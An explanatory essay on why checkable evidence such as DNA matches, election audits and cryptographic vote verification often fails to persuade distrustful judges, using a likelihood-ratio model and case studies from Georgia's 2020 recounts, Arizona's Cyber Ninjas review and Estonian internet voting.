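# Why technically verifiable evidence often fails to persuade distrustful human judges

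## What verifiable evidence is, and why its force depends on trust in the checkers

Verifiable evidence is evidence whose correctness anyone can test by a stated procedure, without taking the word of the person who offers it. One example is a digital signature, a number computed from a message and a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Another is the risk-limiting audit of an election, in which officials draw paper ballots at random and check them by hand, with a preset limit on the chance of missing a wrong outcome. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program, a chip design or a mathematical argument satisfies a precisely written specification. Mathematicians write such proofs in programs called proof assistants.

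These methods often fail to persuade people who distrust each other, although their appeal is that they should. Some voters still doubt an election after a hand count has confirmed the result, and mathematicians can disagree for years over whether a published proof is valid. Sometimes the doubters have had good reasons. The problem also matters for supervising AI systems, because several proposals depend on a person believing evidence that a machine has produced. In some, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In others, an AI system delivers its output with a proof that a computer can check. "Judge" here means anyone who has to decide whether to accept a claim, such as a voter, juror, mathematician, regulator or overseer of an AI system.

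### Who did the checking

The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 is evidence that 8,051 is not a prime number, and a reader with a pencil can check it in a minute. Evidence that a 600-digit number is not prime can have the same form, two factors and a multiplication, but almost nobody will do the multiplication by hand. Most people will only ever hear that somebody ran it on a computer and got the right answer.

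Evidence can be verifiable whether nobody has checked it, someone else has checked it and reported a pass, or the judge has checked it personally, and the difference matters a great deal to the judge. A signature on a file, for example, is verifiable even if no one has tested it. A judge who multiplies a number's claimed factors to confirm them has the evidence itself, while a judge who is told that the multiplication worked has a report, which is only as reliable as whatever produced it. The "checking chain" is everything that must work honestly and correctly for a reported pass to be trustworthy: the people, software, hardware, keys and definitions. Even a judge who runs the check personally seldom avoids relying on the chain entirely, since other people wrote the program and worked out why the procedure is a good one.

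Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, analyzed the position of someone who has only another person's report of the evidence. Person A has evidence for a claim. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are all about A: that A made the necessary inquiry and knows the subject. Hardwig argues that B's learning about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. A statistician would object that a report from a reliable source raises the probability of the claim and so is evidence for it. Hardwig concedes that this depends on what one means by evidence, but maintains the weaker thesis that B's reasons depend logically on A's, which is enough for present purposes.

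Hardwig does not think B is irrational, because nobody could check more than a small fraction of what they believe, and experts are hardly better off than anyone else. His main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then sorted through millions of photographs to find 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced. If B asks another expert, C, to vouch for A, B is still not independent, because B must now trust C about A.

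Hardwig therefore wants laypeople to defer to experts for most purposes, with one large exception. A layperson may rationally refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given way to pressure. Such accusations do more to undermine an expert's claim when a layperson makes them than when another expert does. Experts can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits and will discover the bias, but a judge who cannot run that check has to ask about the motives of those who can.

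### How far a reported pass can move a judge

A short calculation shows the effect of this exception. Let *r* be the judge's probability that the checking chain is sound, and let *a* be the chance that a sound chain passes a false claim. Suppose a sound chain passes every true claim, and a corrupt chain passes every claim, true or false.

If the claim is true, a pass is certain. If the claim is false, a pass can still come about in two ways: the chain is sound and makes a mistake, which has probability *ra*, or the chain is corrupt, which has probability 1 − *r*. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures how far the evidence should move a judge. For a reported pass it is

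1 / (*ra* + 1 − *r*)

and since *ra* cannot be less than zero, the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − *r*).

If a judge gives the chain an even chance of being sound (*r* = 0.5) and the check passes one false claim in twenty (*a* = 0.05), the ratio is 1/0.525, or about 1.9. If the judge initially thought the claim 20 percent likely, a thousand such cases would divide as follows.

| | Chain sound | Chain corrupt |
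|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 100 cases, 100 pass | 100 cases, 100 pass |
| Claim false | 400 cases, 20 pass | 400 cases, 400 pass |

The claim is true in 200 of the 620 passes, so the judge's belief in it should rise from 20 percent to 32 percent. The judge would still think the claim is probably false.

The mathematical quality of the check affects this calculation only through *a*. Replacing the check with one that errs once in a billion times would raise the ratio from 1.9 to 2, and the judge's belief from 32 percent to 33. Trust in the chain makes far more difference. With a check that never errs, the ratio is 10 when the judge gives the chain a 90 percent chance of being sound and 100 when the judge gives it 99 percent. Raising this judge's belief from 20 percent to 95 percent takes a ratio of 76, which requires *r* to be at least 0.987 even with a perfect check.

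A pass can also lower the judge's trust in the chain, which people who offer such evidence may not expect. In the table, only 120 of the 620 passes came from a sound chain, so the judge's trust in the chain should fall from 50 percent to 19 percent. When a claim the judge thought unlikely passes, that is a sign that something is wrong with the checking. The judge therefore becomes slightly more willing to believe the claim but trusts the checkers much less.

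The assumption that a corrupt chain passes every claim is harsh. If the judge suspects only carelessness, and thinks an unsound chain would pass every true claim but only half of the false ones, the ratio in the example rises from 1.9 to 3.6. The assumption that the chain is equally likely to be sound whether the claim is true or false makes the evidence look too strong, because someone who had stolen an election would have every reason to corrupt the audit too. In such cases, the *r* in the formula has to be the judge's trust in the chain supposing the claim is false, which may be much lower than the judge's general trust. In the model, a reported failure is also decisive because no chain ever rejects a true claim, but real chains sometimes do. Finally, the calculation describes how a judge should reason, and experiments are needed to show whether people reason in anything like this way.

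### Opposed checkers and independent checkers

The limit exists because a corrupt chain would have passed the claim anyway. This is not true of an opposed checker, whose suspected bias runs against the claim, such as the losing candidate's own auditor confirming that the candidate lost. If such a checker is corrupt, it will report a failure whatever the facts are. A pass then has probability *r* if the claim is true and *ra* if it is false, so *r* cancels and the ratio is 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.05, the ratio is 20, which is enough to take the judge from 20 percent to 83 percent, whether the judge thought the checker 90 percent or 10 percent likely to be honest. Halving *a* doubles the ratio, and there is no ceiling.

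The cancellation is exact only if the judge is sure which way the checker leans. Suppose the judge suspects that a corrupt auditor from the losing side might have switched sides or might sign without checking, and puts the chance that such an auditor would pass the claim regardless of its truth at 10 percent. At *r* = 0.5, the ratio drops from 20 to about 7, which is still nearly four times the ratio for a pass from a friendly checker. The advantage applies only when the losing candidate's auditor passes the claim. If that auditor reports that the count was wrong, the report has a ratio of about 1.95 against the claim, which makes it as weak as a pass from a friendly checker.

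The other way past the limit is to use several checkers whose failures are independent, so that their ratios multiply. If each has *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.05, two passes give a ratio of 3.6, five give 25, and seven are enough to raise the judge's confidence from 20 percent to above 95. Running the same chain five times achieves almost nothing by comparison, because repetition reduces *a* but not 1 − *r*.

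Independence among checkers is hard to achieve, and the judge also has to believe in it. Auditors who use the same vendor's software, or who were appointed by the same official, may all be wrong for the same reason. A judge who sees a one-in-ten chance that a single conspiracy or bug has compromised every checker will never assign their agreement a likelihood ratio above 10, however many checkers there are.

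### The same arithmetic in DNA evidence

Courts have lived with this problem for decades. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, start from the fact that a laboratory can report a match between samples from different people for two reasons. The two people may share a DNA profile by coincidence, which has a "random match probability" (RMP). Or the profiles may differ and the laboratory may have switched samples, contaminated them or misread the result, which has a "false positive probability" (FPP). The likelihood ratio of a reported match is

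1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP))

This formula is the same as the one for a reported pass, with *a* as the random match probability and 1 − *r* as the false positive probability.

The consequences are severe when little other evidence points to the suspect. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken consider a case in which the police found the suspect by searching a databank, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and one person in a billion has the profile.

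| False positive probability | Odds that the suspect is the source, after a reported match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 |

Commentators at the time generally put the real rate of false positives between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Yet many courts refused to admit a DNA match without a scientifically valid estimate of the probability of a coincidental match, while no court had ever rejected one because it lacked a valid estimate of the laboratory error rate. When DNA evidence was new, some experts testified that false positives were impossible, which was defensible only if the definition of the test excluded human error. In the terms used above, they were testifying about *a* and leaving the jury to assume that *r* was 1.

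An error rate of 1 in 100 is the chance that a match is reported when the profiles differ. Inferring from it that a reported match has a 99 percent chance of being real is what Thompson, Taroni and Aitken call the false positive fallacy. For a suspect with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the chance that the profiles really match, given the report, is about one in eleven.

Their most telling case is Timothy Durham's. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted him of raping an eleven-year-old girl, even though eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The girl had identified him, an examiner found a crime-scene hair similar to his, and a laboratory reported a DNA match. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the rapist's, and the mixture happened to look like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. Retesting is the usual safeguard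 against such errors, but a second analyst may repeat the misreading, and any contamination that occurs before the sample is divided will be in both halves. Two tests that each err 1 time in 100 will both err 1 time in 10,000 only if their errors are independent.

The test in Tulsa persuaded the jury even though it was unsound, and more suspicious jurors would have served justice better. Persuasion is good only when the evidence is sound. People become easier to deceive when a technique raises their trust in a chain of checks without making the chain more trustworthy.

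In *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence* (Schklar and Diamond, 1999), students' existing beliefs about laboratory mistakes and deliberate tampering affected how much weight they gave a DNA match. The study gave 219 psychology students who were eligible for jury duty a two-page account of a sexual assault case, in which an expert testified that the defendant's DNA matched semen found on the victim. Each student read one of seven versions of the testimony, which gave a probability of coincidence, a probability of laboratory error, or both. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) lists the figures for two versions that gave both. One gave a 2 in 100 chance of coincidence and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false positive, and the other reversed the two numbers. By the DNA formula, both versions have a likelihood ratio of 50, because the smaller risk adds almost nothing to the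 larger one. The students combined the two probabilities incorrectly and gave the match less weight than Bayes' theorem prescribes.

This last finding complicates the one before it, because a ratio of 50 is the wrong standard for judging the reasoning of a student who thinks the police may have planted the sample. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, addressed this by asking 541 American adults to estimate the chances of a coincidence, a laboratory error and a frame-up. They put each person's estimates into an extended version of the formula and compared the result with how far that person's belief in the defendant's guilt had moved. The expert in their fictional case described the evidence as either moderate (1 in 100, or an equivalent) or very strong (1 in a million), a 10,000-fold difference. On a scale with tenfold steps, participants moved about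 one step for the moderate evidence and two for the very strong, as if the likelihood ratios had been 10 and 100.

For DNA, that muted response was roughly what the participants' own estimates of what could have gone wrong warranted. The half who saw shoeprint evidence instead moved less than their own estimates warranted. The way the question was asked also affected the answers. When participants had to write down odds themselves, the median shift corresponded to a ratio of only 1.5, although their own estimates implied a median of 98. Some of the apparent stubbornness in studies of this kind may come from how participants are asked to answer.

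Participants also made a mistake in the other direction. Although the expert admitted under cross-examination that the stated figure covered only coincidence, people who heard the more impressive figure gave lower estimates of laboratory error and slightly lower estimates of a frame-up. They took a small *a* to mean a large *r*, which is the inference the early DNA witnesses had invited.

Other experiments leave it unclear how much explicit information about the chain matters. Kaye and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which mock jurors who heard only a one-in-a-billion figure for coincidence convicted twice as often as those who also heard about laboratory error. Reiser (2015), in *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence*, found no effect from including an error rate in the testimony. Kaye and colleagues note that many of these experiments used students,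 short written summaries and no deliberation, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real juries. These findings suggest that people bring beliefs about the checkers to the evidence, and that an expert's stated error rate does not reliably replace those beliefs.

Officials tend to think those beliefs distort jurors' judgment. The US Department of Justice, in *Principles of Forensic DNA for Officers of the Court*, warns that jurors who have heard about laboratory errors or tampering may give DNA "less weight than is scientifically appropriate." They may, but the appropriate weight depends on how reliable the laboratory is. If its false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, a juror is right to give a one-in-a-billion match a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and an expert who mentions only the one-in-a-billion figure is misleading the court.

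### Why a judge may stay unconvinced

When a judge rejects sound evidence, one possible explanation is reasonable distrust of the checking chain. The judge has a low *r*, perhaps for good reasons, so the formula gives a reported pass less weight. Such distrust can even make two people's beliefs diverge after they see the same evidence. Suppose two judges both think a claim 20 percent likely, and both believe that a corrupt checker would pass false claims and reject true ones. One thinks the checker is 90 percent likely to be sound, the other 20 percent. With *a* = 0.05, the same reported pass should raise the trusting judge's estimate to 61 percent and lower the suspicious judge's to 6 percent, without either making an error of reasoning. If this explanation is correct, distrustful people should respond to opposed checkers and to independent ones, but hardly at all to a much lower error rate.

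Motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's identity or wishes, would look similar from outside. A judge who reasons this way would attack the auditors after an unwelcome result and praise them after a welcome one, but the calculation predicts a milder version of that pattern even for a judge with no wishes. In the first example, trust in the chain fell from 50 percent to 19 because the judge had thought the claim unlikely. A judge who initially gave the claim an 80 percent chance of being true would lower trust only to 45 percent after the same pass. Since people's wishes and prior beliefs usually agree, a collapse in trust after an unwelcome result does not by itself show that wishes caused it.

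A better test is to ask judges how much they trust the auditor before they see the result. Suppose a judge says that the auditor is 99 percent likely to be sound and that the claim is 20 percent likely to be true. If the claim then passes a check with *a* = 0.05, the judge should move to about 81 percent. If the judge stays at 20 percent and only then says the auditor was never reliable, reasonable distrust is a poor explanation for the failure to update.

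Sometimes, though, the proof doesn't settle the point in dispute, and a judge who trusts the whole chain can still be right to remain unpersuaded. In *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, Suzuki and Abe (2026) note that a digital signature establishes only two facts: whoever controlled the signing key signed the content, and the content is identical to what that party signed. They assign the decision whether to accept what the content asserts to a separate stage with its own trust assumptions. Similarly, a laboratory can correctly report a DNA match on a sample that somebody planted, which is why Thompson and Newman needed a term for frame-ups. In formal verification, a chip or program can be proved to meet its specification, but the specification may not capture what people wanted to know when they asked whether it was correct.

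A more reputable auditor or a second independent check will not persuade a judge with this kind of objection, because the judge already accepts what the first check found. Evidence about the missing step would help, such as records of who had access to the signing key or testimony about how the sample got to the scene. That evidence is often ordinary testimony and records, which a stranger has no procedure for verifying.

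## The 2020 election in Georgia: recounts, a hand count and a dispute that continued

Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in Georgia in November 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of 5 million. Officials counted the presidential vote three times, once by hand, and Biden led each time. Trump has never conceded, and most Republicans have continued to say in polls that Biden's victory was not legitimate. In January 2026 the FBI seized the 2020 ballots of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. Many of the accusations against the county were baseless, but Philip Stark, the statistician who invented the kind of audit Georgia said it had carried out, raised doubts about the hand count that had some basis.

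### How a risk-limiting audit works

Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe these audits as a way to confirm that the equipment and procedures used to tally votes found the real winners. Auditors check paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. Under Stark's (2023) formal definition, the audit must never change a correct outcome. A 5 percent risk limit means that if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting the result. It does not mean that the reported winner has a 5 percent chance of having lost.

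The most efficient version compares individual ballots with the machine's record of each. Suppose the winner's reported lead is *m*, as a share of all ballots. One misread ballot can inflate that lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine counts a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. If the reported winner did not really win, errors must account for the whole lead, so the machines must have misread at least *m*/2 of the ballots. The chance of drawing *n* ballots at random and finding no error is then at most (1 − *m*/2)^*n*, which falls to the risk limit *α* when *n* is about 2 ln(1/*α*)/*m*.

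In practice auditors use 2.08 instead of 2 so that the audit can recover if it finds a ballot with the worst kind of error. At a 5 percent risk limit, an audit that finds no errors needs about 63 ballots for a 10-point margin and about 623 for a 1-point margin. The sample size hardly depends on the number of voters. If the auditors find errors, they draw more ballots. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) sets out a procedure in which, if the audit ends in a full hand count, that count replaces the reported result.

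Auditors can use samples this small only if they can match each machine record to its paper ballot. Otherwise, they may have to count whole batches. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark calculated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

In the formula for a reported pass, the risk limit caps *a*, the chance that a sound check passes a false claim. It does not affect *r*, the judge's trust in the checking chain. In an election, that trust depends partly on whether the judge believes that the boxes contain every valid ballot and no others, and that the paper shows what the voters chose.

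### Three counts of the same votes

Georgia law required an audit of one statewide race, and Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, a Republican, chose the presidential contest. VotingWorks, a nonprofit that supplied the audit software, judged that a margin of 0.3 percent called for a full manual count rather than a sample (*Risk-Limiting Audit Report*, 2020). Between November 11 and 19, teams in all 159 counties sorted and counted 41,881 batches by hand. Because the margin was under 0.5 percent, Trump could then request a recount, and counties scanned all the ballots again.

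| | Trump | Biden | Biden's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine count, as certified | 2,461,837 | 2,474,507 | 12,670 |
| Hand count | 2,462,857 | 2,475,141 | 12,284 |
| Machine recount | 2,461,854 | 2,473,633 | 11,779 |

The hand count differed from the machine count at the time by 0.1053 percent in total votes and 0.0099 percent in the margin. It also showed that some counties had not uploaded all the memory cards from their scanners. Those counties corrected their totals before the state certified the result.

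VotingWorks wrote in its report that the audit "does not confirm or correct the exact margin of victory" and shows only that the correct winner was reported. Raffensperger went further, saying in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Historic First Statewide Audit of Paper Ballots Upholds Result of Presidential Race* (2020) that the audit had reaffirmed that the state's new voting system "accurately counted and reported results." He later said the audit proved that "no votes were flipped."

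### Stark's criticism

Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, finds no indication of widespread fraud. He argues that neither the audit nor the two machine counts could show who had won, because Georgia ran the election too loosely and recorded most of the votes with untrustworthy machines. He accuses Raffensperger of confusing two claims. Stark's is that officials ran the election badly and have little evidence that the outcome is correct, while Trump's is that strong evidence shows the outcome was wrong.

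Some of Stark's evidence comes from comparing the state's own audit records. During the hand count, teams wrote the tally for each batch on a paper sheet, and other workers entered the tallies into a database. Fulton County's posted files contain 1,927 sheets, but the audit spreadsheet has only 1,916 rows for the county. Stark identified 11 sheets that are missing from the spreadsheet and therefore from the published totals. They record 1,582 votes for Trump, 2,288 for Biden and 65 for Jo Jorgensen, the Libertarian candidate.

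Stark compares these roughly 3,900 votes with the statewide margin of less than 12,000, which makes the omission look more threatening to the outcome than it was, because including the omitted sheets would add 706 votes to Biden's lead. The omission matters more as evidence about the auditors, who apparently never compared the number of sheets with the number of rows.

The three counts also differ at the precinct level. In one Fulton precinct, the first machine count gave Trump 193 election-day votes, the machine recount gave him 162 and the hand count gave him 243. Biden received 88, 73 and 88. The state attributed differences between the hand and machine counts to human error and cited a 2012 study in which error rates reached 2 percent. An error rate of 2 percent cannot explain the difference between 193 and 243 votes. Stark adds that the study was a laboratory exercise with 108 subjects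 and 120 ballots, and that its worst results came from a kind of printout Georgia does not use.

The machine recount also included some ballots more than once. Two batches from the same scanner, scanned about five minutes apart, begin with the same 214 votes in the same order. The sequence includes write-in votes for Willie Nelson and Alexander Hamilton, which makes coincidence implausible. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines listed 2,871 ballots and printed cards that they said the recount had included two or three times. Stark checked a random sample of 100 of the 916 hand-marked ballots on their list and confirmed that 98 had been counted more than once.

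Those 2,871 pieces of paper account for 6,118 scanned images, or 3,247 votes too many. Even if all the extra votes had gone to Biden, removing them would leave him more than 8,500 ahead. But the plaintiffs described their list as a sample from a longer one, and Stark argues that nobody can say how long a complete list would be. The county could produce images for only 168,726 of the 528,776 vote records in its first count. It also did not compare the numbers of people who voted, ballots cast and ballots counted, a check Stark calls the most basic safeguard in an election.

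His last objection would apply even if Fulton had kept perfect records. Georgia requires in-person voters to use ballot-marking devices, touchscreen machines that print the voter's choices on a card. A hacked or misconfigured device could print something other than what the voter chose. Only the voter can catch this, and studies show that few voters check the card and that those who do often miss errors. A hand count of the cards therefore confirms only what the devices printed. The close statewide agreement between the hand and machine totals is evidence against attacks in which the code the scanner reads differs from the text people read, but not against attacks that make both wrong.

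For these reasons, Stark denies that Georgia conducted a risk-limiting audit. Such an audit starts with an inventory of the paper ballots, compiled without relying on the voting system, and Georgia had none. He recommends that officials offer a hand-marked ballot to anyone who wants one, tighten custody of ballots and memory cards, and routinely check that the number of ballots matches the number of voters. He calls recounts and audits without these measures "security theater."

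### The officials' defense of the count

Two years before Stark's paper, the state answered complaints about mismatched tallies by saying that the complainants misunderstood the purpose of the hand count. NPR's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026) quotes a 2022 report by state investigators, who wrote that people counting more than 5 million ballots in 159 jurisdictions will always make errors. The count was meant to confirm the winner, and the investigators considered a 0.0099 percent difference in the margin ample confirmation. The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 General Election Risk Limiting Audit* reports that the highest error rate in any county was 0.73 percent and that most counties found no change.

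Stark calculates that restoring the missing sheets would raise Fulton's discrepancy to 0.87 percent, above VotingWorks' supposed maximum of 0.73 percent. But the two figures are not comparable, because VotingWorks measured the discrepancy in the margin between the candidates, while Stark measured it in the total number of votes. The officials made this confusion likely by calling the 0.73 percent figure an error rate.

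In a 2023 consent order, Fulton County promised to improve its audit process, and the county and the state agreed that its errors were unintentional and had not affected the result. In 2024 the State Election Board reprimanded the county over the double scanning. The Carter Center (2021), an outside observer of the hand count, said the count should increase confidence in the state's elections.

The officials have the stronger argument about who won. The documented errors are too small to reverse Biden's lead, and some of them favored Trump. Double scanning could not have affected the hand count, which used no scanners. But Stark is right that all three counts used the same paper. If someone had added or lost ballots, or if the devices had misprinted them, all three counts would have repeated the error. Raffensperger's claim that no votes were flipped covers both the scanning and everything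 before it, but the counts are good evidence only against faulty scanning and weak evidence about the earlier steps.

Raffensperger is also hard to classify as a checker. He was a Republican who had voted for Trump, which should have made him an opposed checker when he confirmed that Trump had lost. But he was also defending his own conduct of the election and his new voting machines, and he used the audit to defend the machines in the lawsuit over them. A Trump supporter could reasonably suspect that he would have said the audit confirmed the result whatever the teams found.

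### Belief in the result, by party

Polls found little change in public opinion during or after the counts. In mid-November 2020, while Georgia's hand count was under way, 32 percent of Americans polled by Monmouth University said Biden had won through fraud rather than fairly. The figure was the same in January, March and June of 2021. In later polling by The Washington Post and the University of Maryland, the share who said Biden's election was legitimate fell.

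| Percent calling Biden's election legitimate | December 2021 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69 | 62 |
| Democrats | 94 | 91 |
| Independents | 72 | 66 |
| Republicans | 39 | 31 |

Because these polls are national and concern a national election, they cannot isolate the effect of Georgia's counts, but they do rule out a large and lasting change of mind among Republicans.

Winning had a much larger effect. The Pew Research Center found in November 2020 that 21 percent of Trump's voters thought the election had been run well, against 94 percent of Biden's. After Trump won in 2024, 93 percent of his voters thought so, and 84 percent of Kamala Harris's. Georgia audited that election too, this time by sampling, and 381 of the 442 batches matched the machine count exactly, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting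 System Accuracy* (2024). Improvements in auditing between 2020 and 2024 can have changed few people's minds about American elections. The obvious explanation is that voters trusted the result they wanted, although a voter who expected Trump to win both times would also have found the second result easier to believe.

### The FBI takes the ballots

The State Election Board, whose Republican majority is aligned with Trump, subpoenaed Fulton's 2020 records in 2024, and the Justice Department sued for the ballots late in 2025. On January 28, 2026, before either case had ended, FBI agents with a search warrant took more than 650 boxes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Unsealed documents in Fulton raid show FBI relied on election skeptics* (2026) lists the five allegations in the affidavit behind the warrant, all of which state investigators had already examined.

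| Allegation | What the state had found or done |
|---|---|
| The county lacks images of many ballots | State law did not require counties to keep them in 2020 |
| Workers scanned some ballots more than once in the recount | Confirmed for more than 3,000 ballots; the board reprimanded the county |
| Hand-count tallies did not match the ballots in some batches | Confirmed; the county signed the consent order |
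| Observers saw "pristine" absentee ballots with no folds | Investigators searched the batches and found none |
| The county first reported a recount total 17,434 ballots too low, then a higher one | Complainants had used incorrect calculations and irrelevant records |

The first three overlap with what Stark reported. Stark concluded from them that the county could not prove its result, while the FBI treated them as possible signs of a crime. The affidavit does not allege a crime. Fulton County's *Petitioners' Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) quotes the agent's phrase, "If these deficiencies were the result of intentional action," and argues that a hypothetical is not probable cause. The witness who had analyzed the images said that the double-scanning error added votes for Trump.

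Janelle King, a Republican on the State Election Board, told the Journal-Constitution that she did not think the state's investigators had examined every case thoroughly, and that "there's just not a lot of trust and faith there." She did not dispute any particular finding. Because she objected to the investigators themselves, another report from the same office was unlikely to satisfy her.

The seizure also gave Democrats a reason to doubt any discovery that the FBI might announce. Fulton County says that the FBI took the only original set of its records, and it asked the court for a detailed account of how agents had handled them. Dana Barrett, a county commissioner, said that officials could now make up whatever they liked about the contents of the boxes. A fourth count of these ballots would have a weaker chain of custody than the first three.

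The search for wrongdoing has been extensive. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FBI directs hundreds of analysts to its probe* (2026) describes a July memo that assigned 260 staff to check about 708 records each, or about 184,000 in total. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Judge blocks DOJ from getting 2020 Fulton election worker data* (2026) reported that a federal judge blocked the Justice Department that same month from obtaining the names and contact details of thousands of 2020 election workers. In late November, Groves's *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (2026) reported that the investigation had produced no charges after ten months.

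The FBI has not announced a finding. If an administration that wanted to find fraud had the ballots and reported nothing to prosecute, that would be stronger evidence that the count was sound than the FBI's silence is. The county also argues that the five-year time limit has expired on both crimes named in the warrant, in which case prosecutors might have brought no charges whatever the ballots showed.

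On November 24, 2026, a county judge ordered Fulton to give the state board unredacted digital copies of the seized records. The county appealed, and the judge suspended the order the next day, according to ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026). The county objected partly because of ballot secrecy. Groves notes that a Princeton researcher showed earlier in the year how AI could exploit a weakness in Georgia's system to work out how some people voted. If every skeptic could inspect the ballots personally, they wouldn't need to trust a checker, but the inspections could also reveal how some people voted.

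### Arizona: a count run by the losing side

Biden also won Arizona narrowly, by 10,457 votes. In 2021 the Republican leaders of the state senate commissioned their own review of the nearly 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. They hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida company whose chief executive, Doug Logan, had promoted claims that the election was stolen. Groups led by Trump's allies paid most of the cost. Cyber Ninjas therefore had a clear bias against the claim that Biden won.

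The company presented its results that September. Its hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official total and Trump 261 fewer, which widened Biden's lead in the county from 45,109 to 45,469. The reasoning about opposed checkers implies that this should have persuaded a Trump supporter far more than anything Raffensperger said.

There is little sign that the review persuaded Republicans who doubted the result. Three months later, in the Post and Maryland poll of December 2021, 58 percent of Republicans still said that Biden had not been legitimately elected. The poll was not designed to measure the review's effect, and it cannot rule out a small one because the same question was not asked just beforehand. Karen Fann, the Republican senate president who had ordered the review, accepted that its count matched the official one, but Trump said that it had found enough fraudulent votes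 to change the outcome several times over.

Trump could say this because Cyber Ninjas, alongside its count, questioned tens of thousands of ballots in its report, including 23,344 mail ballots from people who it said might have moved house. County officials replied that voters can move temporarily without losing the right to vote, and that the company had matched people by name and year of birth, which mixes up different people. But a Trump supporter who followed the news would have heard a friendly source say both that the count was correct and that many of the ballots might be illegitimate. The second claim deserved little weight, because Cyber Ninjas was expected to report problems, but it was the one its audience wanted to hear.

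The review is therefore a poor test of the prediction that opposed checkers persuade. Logan's company confirmed that officials had counted the paper ballots correctly, but many doubters had come to believe that the ballots themselves were fraudulent. The review left the question open for them, and the federal government has since taken it up again. Groves (2026) reports in *What the raid on Fulton's election warehouse did (and did not) accomplish* that the FBI has also obtained images of Maricopa's 2020 ballots.

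## Internet voting in Estonia: cryptographic checks that most voters cannot follow

Even people who doubted Georgia's paper ballots could picture officials sorting and counting them, but Estonia's online votes have no paper. Estonians have been able to vote over the internet since 2005, and in the parliamentary election of March 2023 they cast 312,181 votes that way, 51 percent of the total. The evidence that officials counted these votes correctly is largely cryptographic. One party had been ahead until the online votes came in, and its leaders called the election stolen.

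### What an online election has to prove

An online election is end-to-end verifiable if people can check that the voter's device sent the vote the voter chose, that the server stored what the device sent, and that officials counted what the server stored. ODIHR, which observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, divides these checks into two kinds in its *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025). Individual verifiability lets voters check their own votes, while universal verifiability lets someone check the whole ballot box to confirm that nobody added, altered or removed votes and that the total is right.

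*Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014) judged the country's earlier system by a demanding standard, that anyone should be able to confirm the count without trusting the computers or the officials. The system failed because it required trust in voters' computers, the servers and the election staff. Estonia introduced a new system, IVXV, in 2017. Its designers first presented it as end-to-end verifiable, but *Testing for Trust* (Treier, 2026) notes that later work in the same line of research conceded that it does not meet the strongest definitions of that term.

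Ballot secrecy makes the standard hard to reach. A bank can give its customers a record of every transaction, but if voters could prove to others how they voted, they could sell their votes, or an employer could demand proof.

### From the voter's computer to the result

The voter downloads an official application, logs in with a state digital identity and picks a candidate. The application encrypts the vote by a method called ElGamal. Before the election, officials generate a private key *x*, which opens votes, and publish the matching public key *y* = *g*^*x*, where *g* is a fixed public number. The arithmetic takes place in a number system in which computing *y* from *x* is easy but nobody knows a practical way to get from *y* back to *x*. To encrypt a vote *v*, the application picks a random number *r* and forms the pair

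(*g*^*r*, *y*^*r* × *v*)

Whoever holds *x* can recover *v* by raising the first number to the power *x*, which gives *y*^*r*, and dividing the second number by the result.

The application then signs the pair with the voter's key. The result resembles a postal vote in two envelopes, where the inner one hides the choice and the outer one identifies the voter. A server at the Information System Authority, the state's IT agency, collects the signed ballots. A separate service keeps its own list of them, so a ballot missing from the server should show up as a mismatch. The signature does not show that the application encrypted the candidate the voter picked, and the application's source code is secret.

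Voters can check for that kind of cheating with a second device. The computer displays a code containing *r* and an identifier for the vote, and the voter scans it with a phone. The phone fetches the stored ballot, divides its second number by *y*^*r* and displays the candidate. In 2023 voters could do this for 30 minutes after voting.

Official statistics show that voters checked roughly 3 to 5 percent of online votes in Estonian elections between 2013 and 2019. Even this small share can expose a large fraud. If each voter independently has a 5 percent chance of checking and an attacker alters 100 votes, the chance that none of those voters will check is less than 1 percent. But an attacker might be able to target people who are unlikely to check, and a voter who sees the wrong candidate has to complain and persuade officials that the error was not the voter's own.

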